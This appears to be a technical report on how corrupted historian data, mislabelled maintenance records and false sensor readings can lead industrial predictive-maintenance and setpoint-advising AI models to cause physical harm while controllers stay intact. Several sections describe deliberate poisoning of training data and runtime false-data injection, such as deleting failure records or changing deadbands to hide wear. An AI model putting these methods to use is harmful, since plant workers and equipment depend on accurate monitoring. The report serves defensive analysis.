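# Physical harm from industrial AI when the controller is intact: corrupted historian data and manipulated sensor inputs

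## How plant data reaches an AI system while the controller stays intact

Refineries, power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The central device is the controller, which follows a fixed program to read sensors and drive valves, pumps or motors. Plant owners can add AI systems, mainly to schedule repairs based on a model's forecast of when equipment will fail (predictive maintenance) and to get advice on process settings such as temperature or pressure.

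An AI system's forecasts and advice about a machine depend entirely on measurements, which come either from live sensors or from the historian, the database that stores a plant's time-stamped process measurements. If the measurements are false, the forecast or advice may be wrong too, and a worn bearing may stay in service or a vessel may run hotter than it should. This can cause physical damage even though nobody has altered the controller, and an inspection that looks only for controller tampering would find nothing.

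The effects of a false value depend heavily on where it enters, so it helps to know the route that plant data normally takes.

### One temperature reading, level by level

Engineers commonly describe plant networks with the Purdue model, whose layers run from Level 0, the devices on the plant floor, up to Levels 4 and 5, the company's business networks. In an invented example, a compressor in a chemical plant has a temperature sensor in the oil that leaves its main bearing. The sensor and the valve that lets cooling water into the oil cooler both belong to Level 0. At ten o'clock the sensor measures 68 °C.

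The reading goes to the controller, at Level 1, which compares it with the setpoint, the target value for a process variable. Here the setpoint is 65 °C, so the controller opens the cooling valve a little further. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a control loop. A sensor sends a measurement, the controller uses its algorithm and the setpoint to calculate a response, and an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the process. These loops repeat continuously, in cycles of milliseconds to minutes.

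A copy of the reading then travels to the supervisory system at Level 2, which gathers data from many controllers and displays it to operators. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new setpoints back down. The compressor's 68 °C therefore appears on an operator's screen some seconds after the valve has moved.

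At Level 3, the historian stores the value with its timestamp, alongside the valve position and the compressor's speed. MITRE's *Assets*, part of a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, describes a common hierarchy in which lower-level historians collect data and a plant-level historian aggregates it, so the value a model reads may have been copied more than once. Real plants depart from this layering. NIST's general diagram of a supervisory system puts the historian on the same local network as the operators' screens, and NIST warns that actual systems are often hybrids.

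The AI model usually receives plant data at this point. Joint guidance published in December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, lists predictive maintenance based on historian data as a Level 3 use of AI, along with recommendations to operators. But its table also includes small pre-trained models inside some Level 1 controllers and, at Level 2, models that check for early signs of equipment trouble.

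The route forks at Level 1, where the controller uses the reading in its own loop and a copy goes upward. A false value that enters before the fork reaches both the controller and the AI system, while one that enters after it reaches only the systems further up.

### What the models take in and put out

A predictive maintenance model takes in a history of sensor readings and commonly puts out an estimate of remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles a machine should run before it needs repair or replacement. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, set this out for aircraft engines. If an engine has *r* sensors, its readings at time *t* form a list of *r* numbers,

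x(t) = [s₁(t), s₂(t), …, sᵣ(t)],

and the lists for successive times, side by side, make a table with one row per sensor. From that table the model estimates RUL at time *t*. The system sends an alert when the estimate falls below the smallest RUL at which the operator still considers the engine safe. In the arrangement that Mode and colleagues describe, storage on the aircraft collects the readings and transmits them in batches to a ground station, where a database keeps them and passes them to the model. The database does the job that a historian does in a plant.

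The comparison with a threshold can fail through suppression, in which failing equipment looks healthy and does not get a needed intervention, or through a false alarm, in which healthy equipment appears to need one. Suppose planners in the invented compressor plant order a new bearing whenever estimated RUL drops below 14 days. If the true RUL is 10 days but the model estimates 40, they do not order one. The bearing keeps wearing, and the harm comes from the missed repair, even though the model has not moved a valve or stopped a motor.

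As the bearing wears and gives off more heat, the controller opens the cooling valve wider to hold the oil at 65 °C. The temperature may hardly change for weeks while the valve position drifts steadily. A model therefore needs both records to detect the wear, and a false valve position could mislead it as badly as a false temperature.

A model that recommends operating settings takes in the current state of the process and outputs a value for one or more setpoints. For example, it might recommend raising the oil temperature from 65 °C to 70 °C to save cooling water. An operator may read the recommendation and enter it, or the plant may allow the AI system to write the setpoint itself. Neither route requires unusual behaviour from the controller, which normally receives its setpoints from outside. NIST's guide describes operators setting setpoints from their screens, supervisory controllers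 sending them to field controllers, and nested loops in which one loop determines the setpoint of another.

Errors from the two kinds of model also take effect at different speeds. A wrong setpoint changes the process as fast as the process can respond, while a wrong RUL estimate does damage as fast as the machine wears out, which usually leaves time for an inspection or a second opinion.

### What counts as controller compromise

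Controller compromise is an unauthorised change to a controller's program, firmware or configuration, or unauthorised commands sent to it. The program is the logic written for the particular plant, and the firmware is the device's underlying software. Configuration includes the parameters the program uses. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* gives the example of a motor program with a parameter for how many seconds in total the motor should run. Changing that number changes what the motor does without altering the program.

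Commands are a separate case because a device can obey a harmful one without being altered. MITRE's *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020) cites an incident in Dallas in which intruders sent messages that set off tornado sirens across the city when no tornado was coming. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* distinguishes command messages, which instruct a device, from reporting messages, which carry data about the state of the process. A false measurement is a reporting message, so it is not controller compromise as defined here, though it can do great harm.

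An authorised command does not compromise the controller, however bad the setpoint. This applies both to an operator and to an AI system that has the plant's permission to write setpoints. If an intruder took over that AI system and sent a setpoint of their own choosing, the command would be unauthorised and the controller would count as compromised. If the intruder instead falsified the readings, and the AI system arrived at the same setpoint by its normal calculation, the controller would count as intact. The physical result could be identical, but the evidence would differ, because in the second case the command log would contain only permitted commands from a permitted sender.

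### Three cases with an intact controller

**Only the AI's copy of the data is false.** In the invented plant, the historian holds 61 °C for ten o'clock, but the sensor measured 68 °C. The controller received the true value and cools the oil correctly, so the false value has no immediate physical effect. Any later damage must come through the model's output and what people or machines do with it, so this case shows most clearly what the AI system contributes. The case also includes false readings from a sensor that only the AI system uses, such as a vibration sensor added for maintenance.

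**A sensor shared by the AI and the controller gives false readings.** Suppose the oil sensor reads 7 degrees too low. The controller receives a reading of 61 °C, partly closes the cooling valve, and keeps adjusting it until the sensor reads 65 °C. The oil is then at 72 °C, but the model receives a steady 65 °C, which looks normal.

This is a borderline case. The controller is intact by the definition, because its program, firmware and configuration are unchanged and no one has sent it an unauthorised command. Yet its actions are wrong, and the oil would overheat just the same if the plant had no AI system. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case in a trial at SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. False readings put a tank's level at 1,100 mm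 for about seven minutes, and the controller kept a pump running because of them while the real level fell below the low mark. With enough time, the paper says, the tank could have run empty and the pumps could have been damaged. The trial is good evidence that a false reading can move real water through an unaltered controller, but it cannot show how much an AI system would add to the danger, because none was involved.

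**The AI writes a setpoint and the controller follows it.** In this case, both the sensor and the controller may be working correctly. If the AI system sets the oil temperature to an unsafe 85 °C, the controller will bring the oil to that temperature and hold it there. Whether this causes damage depends on limits elsewhere, including any safety instrumented system, which is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when it passes a limit.

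In practice, the cases can overlap. The controller never uses the historian's copy of the data, but a false record in that copy may lead a model to recommend a bad setpoint, which the controller then applies by adjusting the valve.

### Training data, live readings and intent

False data can also reach a model either during training or while it is in use. Training-time corruption means false or altered records, whether accidental or deliberate, in the data used to build or retrain a model. The model learns from these records and will misjudge accurate readings until someone retrains it, even if the records have since been corrected. Runtime manipulation is the deliberate alteration of the readings a trained model receives while in use. This doesn't change the model, so the model's estimates recover once true readings replace the false ones.

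Runtime manipulation and training-time corruption are less distinct in a plant that retrains its models regularly. If the historian stores the altered sensor readings, they also corrupt the data used for the next retraining.

A sensor that drifts with age, or a clock that stamps records an hour late, can produce the same data as an attacker would. Runtime manipulation is deliberate by definition, so an accidental error in live readings is better called a sensor or data fault. The distinction may not affect the immediate physical consequence, but it matters for detection. An attacker may have reason to keep false readings within plausible limits and to introduce them when a machine is close to failure, whereas a fault involves no such intent.

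SWaT's own records contain an accidental example. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page from iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, explains that recording of seven days of "normal" operation began while a storage tank was being emptied. For the first 30 minutes, the tank's level changes although the records show no water flowing in or out. iTrust later supplied a second version without that half hour. The level readings were correct but mislabelled, so a model trained on the earlier version would have been given 30 minutes of maintenance work as normal operation.

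### The two test beds

Two sources of data recur throughout the experimental work. One is C-MAPSS, the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, a NASA program that simulates a large airliner engine. NASA's *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* puts the engine in the class of about 90,000 pounds of thrust. Researchers mostly use records from the program rather than the program itself. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) describes these records as the histories of a fleet of engines of one type. Each engine starts with a different and undisclosed amount of ordinary wear, runs normally, and develops a fault at some point. In the training files, the fault grows until the engine fails. The test files end before failure, and the task is to predict how many cycles remain. NASA supplies the true answers for checking.

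Each row covers one operating cycle and has 26 columns: the engine number, the cycle number, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. The simulation adds noise to the sensor readings. The records come in four sets that differ in difficulty.

| Set | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 (compressor) |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 (compressor) |
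| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 (compressor, fan) |
| FD004 | 248 | 249 | 6 | 2 (compressor, fan) |

These engines are simpler than real ones. According to the documentation of a successor dataset, *Run to Failure Simulation Under Real Flight Conditions Dataset*, the earlier records cover only six snapshots of cruising flight, and the onset of abnormal wear does not depend on how the engine has previously flown. The files are also finished recordings, with no engine or engine controller to respond, so changing a sensor column changes only the model's estimate. Such experiments therefore reproduce the case in which only the AI's copy of the data is false, even when they are meant to represent a compromised sensor.

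SWaT is a working plant that, according to iTrust, opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, from raw water intake through fine filtration to reverse osmosis. *SWaT* (2016), the paper that introduced it, explains that a local controller runs each stage autonomously. A supervisory workstation and a historian sit above the controllers. For the best-known dataset, Goh and colleagues ran the plant continuously for 11 days, seven normal and four with attacks, while the historian logged 51 sensors and actuators every second, producing 946,722 samples. Their paper counts 36 attacks, but iTrust's page gives 41.

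Not all of these attacks left the controllers intact. Goh and colleagues assumed that controller firmware did not change, but that is only one part of the definition of an intact controller. In one trial they held a tank's reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes and also shut off a pump, aiming to make the tank overflow. The false level alone would be a shared-sensor case, but switching off the pump is an unauthorised command. The paper sorts its 36 attacks by how many points and stages of the plant they touched, so that total is not a count of attacks on an intact controller.

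SWaT includes the physical response that C-MAPSS lacks, but its 2015 recordings don't show a machine wearing out over months or an AI system recommending setpoints. Neither test bed covers the whole sequence from a false record to a model's output, a person's decision, and a broken machine.

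## How historian records become wrong

*Snapshot and archive counters*, a page from the industrial equipment maker Rockwell Automation, says a historian record contains a value, a timestamp and an identifier for the point, which is the individual sensor or signal. The point's name and unit of measurement are in a separate definition that applies to all of its records. Most records arrive automatically, but some come from manual input and laboratory systems.

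Any of these parts can be wrong, but records that are individually correct can also mislead a model. Historians often store only some sensor readings, and they may return a calculated value when queried.

### Sampling and compression

The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes a standard for exchanging plant data. The part on historians includes settings for the shortest and longest time between stored values. If the two are equal and above zero, the historian samples at that fixed interval. A historian that samples every ten seconds may have no record of a two-second pressure surge.

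Many historians also save space by leaving out small changes. In the simplest method, software between the plant and the archive ignores any reading inside a deadband, a fixed range either side of the last value it reported. GE's *The Compression Section* explains that the band re-centres on each newly reported value. The table uses invented figures to show how this affects the record of a worn bearing, with one vibration reading a week and a deadband of 0.5 mm/s either side.

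| Day | Measured vibration (mm/s) | Stored value (mm/s) | Latest value a model can read (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | none | 2.0 |
| 14 | 2.4 | none | 2.0 |
| 21 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 28 | 2.8 | none | 2.6 |
| 35 | 3.0 | none | 2.6 |
| 42 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The bearing's vibration rises steadily by 60% over six weeks, but the model's input stays level except for two jumps. Although every stored value is correct, the bearing appears unchanged until day 21.

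A wider deadband hides larger changes, and engineers can widen it by accident. GE warns that some servers apply the whole deadband on both sides of the last value, making it twice as wide as on other servers, so the same setting can hide a change twice as large. Someone able to alter the setting could also hide a slow rise without editing any readings.

Other methods lose less data. *Exception reporting* (2025), from the industrial software company AVEVA, describes a deadband that also passes on the reading just before the one that crossed it. In the invented example, the reading of 2.4 from day 14 would then reach the historian on day 21, a week late.

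AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) describes a further filter, swinging-door compression, which follows the slope of the data. Let *a* be the last archived value, at time tₐ, and *s* the most recent reading, at time tₛ. If the plant allows a deviation of *d*, the method calculates two limiting slopes:

upper = (s + d − a) / (tₛ − tₐ)

lower = (s − d − a) / (tₛ − tₐ)

When a new reading arrives, the software calculates the slope from *a* to that reading. If the slope lies between the limits, the software replaces *s* with the new reading and recalculates the limits, which may narrow but never widen. If the slope lies outside the limits, the software archives *s* and starts again with *s* as the new *a*. The bearing's weekly readings all lie on one line, so this method could drop every reading between the first and last and still recover the rise by redrawing the line. However, it loses a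 brief bump smaller than the allowed deviation.

Limiting the time between archived values also reduces the risk. AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* (2024) recommends a maximum of eight hours, and suggests setting the allowed deviation to the instrument's precision. The time limit works only when new readings arrive, because the historian does not create values when none arrive.

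With settings like these, compression may do little harm. *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023) describes a refinery study that simulated both filters in a spreadsheet on 14 signals. The filters removed between 0.2% and 95% of the stored readings, but the largest difference between the original and compressed data stayed below the instrument's precision on every signal. Bregenzer works for AVEVA, the settings were modest, and none of the signals measured vibration. Still, the result suggests that the danger comes mainly from coarse or forgotten settings, and that compression tuned to the instrument is unlikely to cause a missed failure.

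### Interpolation and averages

According to AVEVA's *Compression guidelines* (2024), the archive stores actual values received from the source, not interpolations or averages. The historian returns an estimate when someone requests a value for a time at which none is stored.

The OPC Foundation defines two ways to fill a gap between recorded values. Suppose the historian records a 10 at noon and a 20 ten seconds later. Sloped interpolation draws a straight line between them, which gives 15 at the halfway point, while stepped interpolation keeps the earlier value and gives 10. The wrong choice can make the data show events that never happened. If a pump's record is 0 for off and 1 for on, sloped interpolation can return 0.5, as if the pump were half running. It can also make a sudden jump in vibration look like a gradual rise.

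If no later value has been stored yet, the standard's default is to hold the last known one. A model that reads the bearing's vibration on day 14 therefore gets 2.0 mm/s. An engineer who requests the day-14 value a week later, after the historian has stored 2.6, can get 2.4 by sloped interpolation. The engineer's training data would then be more accurate than the data the model receives in use, and tests on that training data would overstate the model's performance.

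Averages can mislead because compressed records are unevenly spaced. In a hypothetical hour, a bearing stays at 60 °C for 50 minutes, and the historian stores one value. The temperature then fluctuates around 80 °C for ten minutes, and the historian stores nine. A plain average of the ten values is 78 °C, while a time-weighted average is about 63 °C. The OPC standard offers both calculations, so two engineers can export different averages for the same machine even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

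Averaging can also hide short peaks. If vibration is 2 mm/s for 59 minutes and 8 mm/s for one minute, the hourly average is 2.1 mm/s. Someone who could change the averaging period, or the formula behind a calculated point, could hide such a peak without altering the stored measurements.

### Quality flags and gaps

Historians can attach a quality flag to each value, such as good, uncertain or bad. An example archive from the OPC Foundation contains readings of 30, 40 and 50 at ten-second intervals. The 40 fits the sequence, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it without the bad flag and two notes attached to it. In the first note, an operator recorded that the scan had failed. The later note adds that nobody could verify the value.

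Flags do not always show how long a problem lasted. GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression* explains that when several bad readings arrive in a row, the software collects only the first. A fault lasting eight hours may leave a single bad record, the same as a fault lasting a minute, so anyone who judges a sensor by counting bad records will underestimate how long the fault lasted.

Calculations can also carry bad values forward. *Aggregate List*, from Canary Labs, another historian maker, describes two ways to estimate the value at the start of an averaging period. One uses the last value not flagged as bad, and the other uses the value immediately before the period even if it is flagged as bad.

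A lost connection can also leave a gap in the record. If a historian reconnects after several minutes and receives a reading with the same source timestamp as the last one it stored, the OPC standard treats the data as complete. If the timestamp is later, the historian may have missed readings, and the standard requires it to record a bad status from the moment the connection broke. Software that ignores this status may draw a straight line across the gap.

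A frozen sensor is harder to notice because it may keep sending its last value, flagged as good. *Improving PI System data reliability* (Bregenzer, 2023) includes stale and flat-lined data among the faults that plants should monitor. Compression makes a frozen sensor look like a very steady machine, since both can leave the same few records.

### Clocks, late data and corrections

The OPC standard distinguishes the time at a reading's source from the time at the server, and historians select data by source time. If the source's clock is wrong, the historian stores a correct reading under the wrong time. An older version of GE's historian stores data dated up to 20 minutes ahead, so it would still accept readings from a clock running 15 minutes fast. If the vibration sensor has that clock and the motor has an accurate one, vibration will seem to rise 15 minutes after the change in motor load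 that caused it.

Some data arrives late for good reasons. A laboratory may analyse an oil sample on Thursday and enter the result under Monday, when a technician took the sample. The OPC standard does not require a modification record when a historian first inserts such data. The archive can then make the result appear to have been available on Monday, and a model trained on the archive will have learned from information that did not exist until Thursday. AVEVA's historian also exempts late readings from compression, so a back-filled day may contain many more records than the days around it and weigh more heavily in a plain average.

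Historians allow manual corrections because sensors fail, drift out of calibration or lose their connection. The OPC standard provides for keeping the original value and details of who changed it. According to AVEVA's *Edit an archived event value* (2024), the company's historian flags an edited value as "substituted" but does not let users change a stored time, so they must add a new record instead. If a technician adds a record with the correct time but forgets to delete the original, the historian will hold two records of one measurement. A technician can also correct the wrong machine's data, or replace an alarming but accurate reading after mistaking it for a sensor fault.

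Changing a measurement's name or units can alter the meaning of its whole history. GE's *Tag Configuration* explains that when users delete a point from GE's historian by the ordinary method, the data remains but nobody can use the name again. A plant that later restores the measurement must give it a new name, which splits the machine's history in two. An engineer who exports only the newer part may mistake an old machine for a new one.

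The table gives invented examples of how each part of a record can go wrong by accident or through a deliberate change.

| What is wrong | Possible accident | Possible deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A sensor drifts and reads low | High vibration readings become normal ones |
| Timestamp | A clock misses the change to summer time | A temperature peak moves to a planned shutdown, where it looks harmless |
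| Quality flag | Software treats an uncertain value as good | Readings from a broken sensor become "good" |
| Missing period | A network connection fails | Two hours of rising pressure disappear |
| Sensor name | A technician swaps two cables | Readings from a worn machine appear under a healthy one's name |
| Unit | A new sensor measures absolute pressure, but the label still means pressure above the atmosphere | A changed label shifts the apparent pressure by about one bar |

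Editing a record with the historian's own tools usually leaves traces, such as flags and audit entries, but these help only if they survive the next step and someone checks them.

### Exports

Engineers often build a model from an exported file, and the export can introduce errors that are not in the historian. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes training sets that combine historian exports with alarm logs, operators' notes and automated processing. Abnormal periods can enter the "normal" data because a label is missing, an event's recorded start and end do not line up with the readings, or someone merges files carelessly. The mislabelled half hour in the SWaT water plant's records was an error of this kind.

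Preparing data for analysis can also discard evidence of faults. Before testing on the SWaT data, Ozbek and colleagues removed the timestamps, dropped invalid rows and deleted seven columns that never changed. These choices are reasonable for a controlled comparison, but in a working plant, removing timestamps would hide clock errors, and a column that never changes may be the only sign of a frozen sensor. Similarly, an export without quality flags would make the OPC Foundation's bad reading of 40 indistinguishable from a good one.

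If someone altered the exported file, the historian itself would still be correct. An inspector who checked only the historian would miss the change, so the file also needs to be compared with the source.

### Maintenance records

Sensor readings show how a machine behaved, but usually not when it failed or what was wrong with it. That information comes from maintenance records, which plants commonly keep in a separate work-order system and technicians often enter after the job. NASA's simulated engine data avoids this problem because each training file ends when the engine fails. In a plant, someone has to combine the sensor and maintenance records, and the combined data can contain errors even if every sensor reading is accurate.

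For a model that predicts RUL, the correct answer at time *t* is the failure time minus *t*:

RUL(t) = T − t

If the recorded failure time is late by *e* days, every answer in that machine's history becomes too large by *e* days:

recorded RUL(t) = (T + e) − t = RUL(t) + e

In a hypothetical case, a compressor bearing fails on 3 March and a technician closes the work order on 15 March. If an engineer uses the closing date as the failure date, every predicted failure date will be 12 days late. A plant that orders new bearings 14 days before the predicted failure would then order them only 2 days before the actual one.

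The opposite error occurs when a record counts an early replacement as a failure. Suppose a crew replaces a healthy bearing during a planned shutdown because the machine is already open. The bearing's remaining life then appears to reach zero when it may have had months left. A model trained on many such records could learn to raise false alarms.

Fault labels can also be wrong. A technician may choose "motor" from a menu because the motor tripped, although a worn bearing caused the trip. Someone may enter a repair under the neighbouring compressor or not enter it at all. Vibration then drops for no apparent reason, and the model may learn that worn bearings sometimes recover. Someone could also cause any of these errors deliberately by altering the maintenance system, without touching the historian, and checking the sensor data alone would not reveal a changed date or label.

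### Why historians are exposed

Outside the control room, engineers use historians to investigate faults, planners to schedule repairs, and managers to compare production. AVEVA promotes its historian as a single source of data for decision-makers "within operations and beyond", with a link to a cloud platform for sharing data from any location. That is a sales claim, but it describes the arrangement that creates the exposure, a single database connected to both the plant and the business. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020) warn in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, a NIST report, that control systems become more vulnerable as companies connect them to business systems and allow remote access. The danger of false records depends on who can write to the historian, and most business users only need to read from it.

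Altering a historian's records need not disturb the running process, because the controller does not read them. The change is easy to miss because product quality stays the same and no process alarm sounds. If an AI system calculates the plant's setpoints from historian data, however, an alteration could show up quickly.

The best-known policy recommendation for protecting historians is aimed mainly at data theft rather than corruption. It is the first of three recommendations in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Cary and Cebul worried that an attacker who copied the data could train a model of the plant and rehearse an attack on it, which would make a real attack more likely to succeed.

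As evidence, Cary and Cebul cited an experiment in which researchers modelled a water treatment test bed from historian data alone and found 27 ways to make a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real test bed, but it lacked the offline mechanical protection that might have prevented damage in a full plant. Cary and Cebul expected the technique to help only already advanced attackers. They urged operators to follow existing federal guidance and to work with US security agencies and national laboratories to protect historians better.

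The argument for keeping historian data secret supports protecting historians, but secrecy would not ensure that the data was correct, and the argument does not show that anyone has falsified a historian's records. The brief reviews several real attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the 2016 blackout in Kyiv, but reports no case of altered historian records. Ozbek and colleagues assume a compromised historian in a stress test. There is stronger evidence for accidental errors, since the OPC standard provides for correcting data from failed and uncalibrated sensors as a routine part of running a historian.

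## How corrupted records distort a predictive maintenance model

Training reduces years of plant records to a much smaller set of numbers, such as an alarm threshold, an average lifetime or the weights of a neural network. The model then applies those numbers to each new reading. Corrupted training records cause harm by shifting those numbers.

### An alarm set from "healthy" records

In an invented plant, an engineer collects vibration readings from a period when a pump was supposedly healthy. The engineer sets the alarm at the mean plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter around the mean, and if they follow the usual bell curve, only about one healthy reading in 740 lies above such a threshold. The clean readings have a mean of 2.0 mm/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 mm/s, which gives

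threshold = 2.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 mm/s.

Now suppose that 5% of the records come from a time when the pump was faulty and vibrated at 4.0 mm/s. The mean hardly moves:

mean = 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 2.1 mm/s.

The standard deviation more than doubles, because it depends on squared distances from the mean and the fault readings lie far away. Its square, the variance, combines the ordinary scatter of the healthy readings with the gap between the two groups:

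variance = 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (4.0 − 2.0)² = 0.228.

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.48 mm/s, and the threshold becomes

threshold = 2.1 + 3 × √0.228 ≈ 3.53 mm/s.

If a new fault raises the vibration from 2.0 mm/s by 0.1 mm/s a week, the vibration reaches the correct threshold after 6 weeks and the corrupted one after about 15. This is suppression, and its effect depends on how long the bearing lasts. A bearing that would last 30 weeks can still be repaired in time, but one that fails in week 12 does so before any warning.

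Low false readings can also raise the threshold. If the 5% were zeros from a disconnected sensor, the mean would fall to 1.9 mm/s, but the standard deviation would again be 0.48 mm/s and the threshold would be 3.33 mm/s. The fault would take 13 weeks to reach the threshold.

Corruption can also cause false alarms. Suppose a frozen sensor supplied half of the records, all exactly 2.0 mm/s. The scatter would look smaller than it is, the threshold would drop to about 2.42 mm/s, and roughly one healthy reading in 60 would set off the alarm.

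### Why a median-based alarm resists

The engineer could use the median instead, which is the middle value when the readings stand in order. The matching measure of scatter is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for bell-shaped data, so the alarm becomes

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

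On the clean readings, this also gives a threshold of 2.6 mm/s. With 5% fault readings, the median is 2.01 mm/s, the scaled MAD is 0.21 mm/s, and the threshold rises only to 2.65 mm/s. The growing fault reaches that threshold after about six and a half weeks.

The median is less affected because it depends on the order of the readings, not their size. A fault reading counts as one more value above the middle, whether it is 4 mm/s or 40 mm/s. If the false readings in the example were 40 mm/s, the mean-based threshold would rise to about 29 mm/s, while the median-based threshold would stay at 2.65 mm/s.

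The table extends the invented example to larger shares of fault readings at 4.0 mm/s.

| Share of fault readings | Mean-based threshold (mm/s) | Weeks until the fault reaches it | Median-based threshold (mm/s) | Weeks until the fault reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.60 | 6 | 2.60 | 6 |
| 5% | 3.53 | 15 | 2.65 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 4.09 | 21 | 2.71 | 7 |
| 20% | 4.86 | 29 | 2.89 | 9 |

When fault readings make up 10% of the records, the mean-based threshold is higher than the fault readings, so a pump vibrating as badly as the faulty one in the records would not set off the alarm. The median-based threshold rises more slowly, but it also becomes useless as the share of fault readings nears half, because the middle value may then be a fault reading.

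This resistance can also cause false alarms, because a minority of records has little effect on the median even when those records are genuine. Suppose the pump is healthy but runs at high load 10% of the time, and normally vibrates at 3.0 mm/s under that load. The median-based threshold would be about 2.71 mm/s, so every spell of high load would cause a false alarm. The mean-based threshold would be about 3.17 mm/s and would cause almost none. An engineer can avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each load, if the historian recorded the load correctly.

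### Missing failures and wrong labels

A label is the answer attached to a training record, such as the number of days until failure. In another invented plant, ten pumps of one type last 400 days on average. Three of them fail at 250 days, and each of the other seven runs for more than 400. Someone deletes the three early failures, or a data-cleaning rule drops them because their histories are short. The average becomes

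(10 × 400 − 3 × 250) / 7 ≈ 464 days.

A model that subtracts a pump's age from the average lifespan would now predict that a 240-day-old pump has 224 days left instead of 160. A short-lived pump of that age has 10. The average overestimated that pump's remaining life even before the deletion, but the full records showed that three pumps in ten fail by day 250, whereas the edited records show no failures that early. A more capable model, which uses sensor readings to identify short-lived pumps, would be harmed even more because the deletion removes every example of the pattern it needs.

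A median offers no protection here. It limits the influence of odd records that are present, but it cannot restore records that are missing.

Each deletion matters more because failure records are scarce. *Improving Semi-Supervised Learning for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation Through Self-Supervision* (2021) points out that engineers can label data for remaining useful lifetime (RUL) only after a machine has failed, while data from healthy machines is plentiful. Someone could therefore mislead a model by removing a few failure records from an archive of millions.

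When a failure record is present but has the wrong date, the effect depends on the labelling rule. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses a capped rule for engines:

RUL = min(last recorded cycle − current cycle, 125).

If the last recorded cycle is 20 cycles too late, labels from the engine's early life are still 125. The entire error falls in the last 125 cycles, when maintenance planners most need an accurate estimate.

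For data with no measured onset of wear, the same paper assigns labels by position in the machine's history. The first 55% of the rows go into the healthiest class, the next 25% into a middle class and the last 20% into the worst. The paper describes these labels as stand-ins for measurements of wear. They also depend on the file ending in the right place. In a hypothetical history of 100 rows that ends when a bearing fails, the worst class begins after row 80. If someone forgets to cut the file there and it includes 25 more rows from after the repair, the worst class begins after row 100. The failing bearing's last 20 rows are then put in the middle class, and the new bearing's healthy readings are labeled as the worst wear.

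Some models predict only whether a machine will fail within a set period, called the prediction horizon. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) explains that engineers can train such a model by labelling readings within the horizon as faulty and readings from failure-free periods as healthy. The hypothetical compressor bearing failed on 3 March, but its work order closed on 15 March. With a 14-day horizon, the faulty period should start on 17 February, but using the work order's closing date moves the start to 1 March. Twelve days of readings from a bearing close to failure then enter the training data as healthy.

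### Why a test on the same history misses the error

Engineers normally hold back part of the history and test the finished model on it. This test can expose a model that has only memorised its training records, but not an error that both parts of the history share. If every recorded failure date is 12 days late, a model that reproduces the records perfectly will overestimate RUL by 12 days. The RUL labels in the held-back data are also 12 days too long, so the measured error is zero.

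Testing on corrupted records can make the worse model look better. In the invented vibration example with 10% fault readings, the mean-based threshold of 4.09 mm/s produces no alarms on the "healthy" history. The correct threshold of 2.6 mm/s produces what look like false alarms on about 10% of it. An engineer who wanted to reduce false alarms would therefore choose 4.09 mm/s.

Operating results correct such a mistake only slowly. As *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* notes, checking a remaining useful life (RUL) prediction requires waiting until the end of the machine's life, which is more than a year for pumps that last 400 days. If a crew replaces a pump early because of the model's prediction, nobody finds out how long it would have run.

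Accurate records can also make a model look better than it is, if a test includes data that the plant would not have. *Improving Semi-Supervised Learning* criticises earlier studies for training partly on unlabelled histories that ran closer to failure than a plant could realistically expect. The published results may therefore have been too optimistic.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated water-plant records

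Ozbek and colleagues measured how much contamination different kinds of anomaly detector can tolerate. These models learn from past records what normal operation looks like and flag readings that depart from it. They do not estimate RUL, but like the vibration alarm, they are vulnerable to false records in the "normal" data, which change what they treat as normal.

The researchers trained 11 detectors on the SWaT records and contaminated the training data in three ways:

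- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records to the normal data.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records that lay closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The researchers added or altered a number of records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. For most detectors, that data held about 277,000 records, so 1% was about 2,800 records, or about 46 minutes of data at SWaT's rate of one record a second. They repeated each test with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

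They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of attack records that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows each detector's score after training on clean data and the largest drop in that score across the 12 combinations of corruption method and amount.

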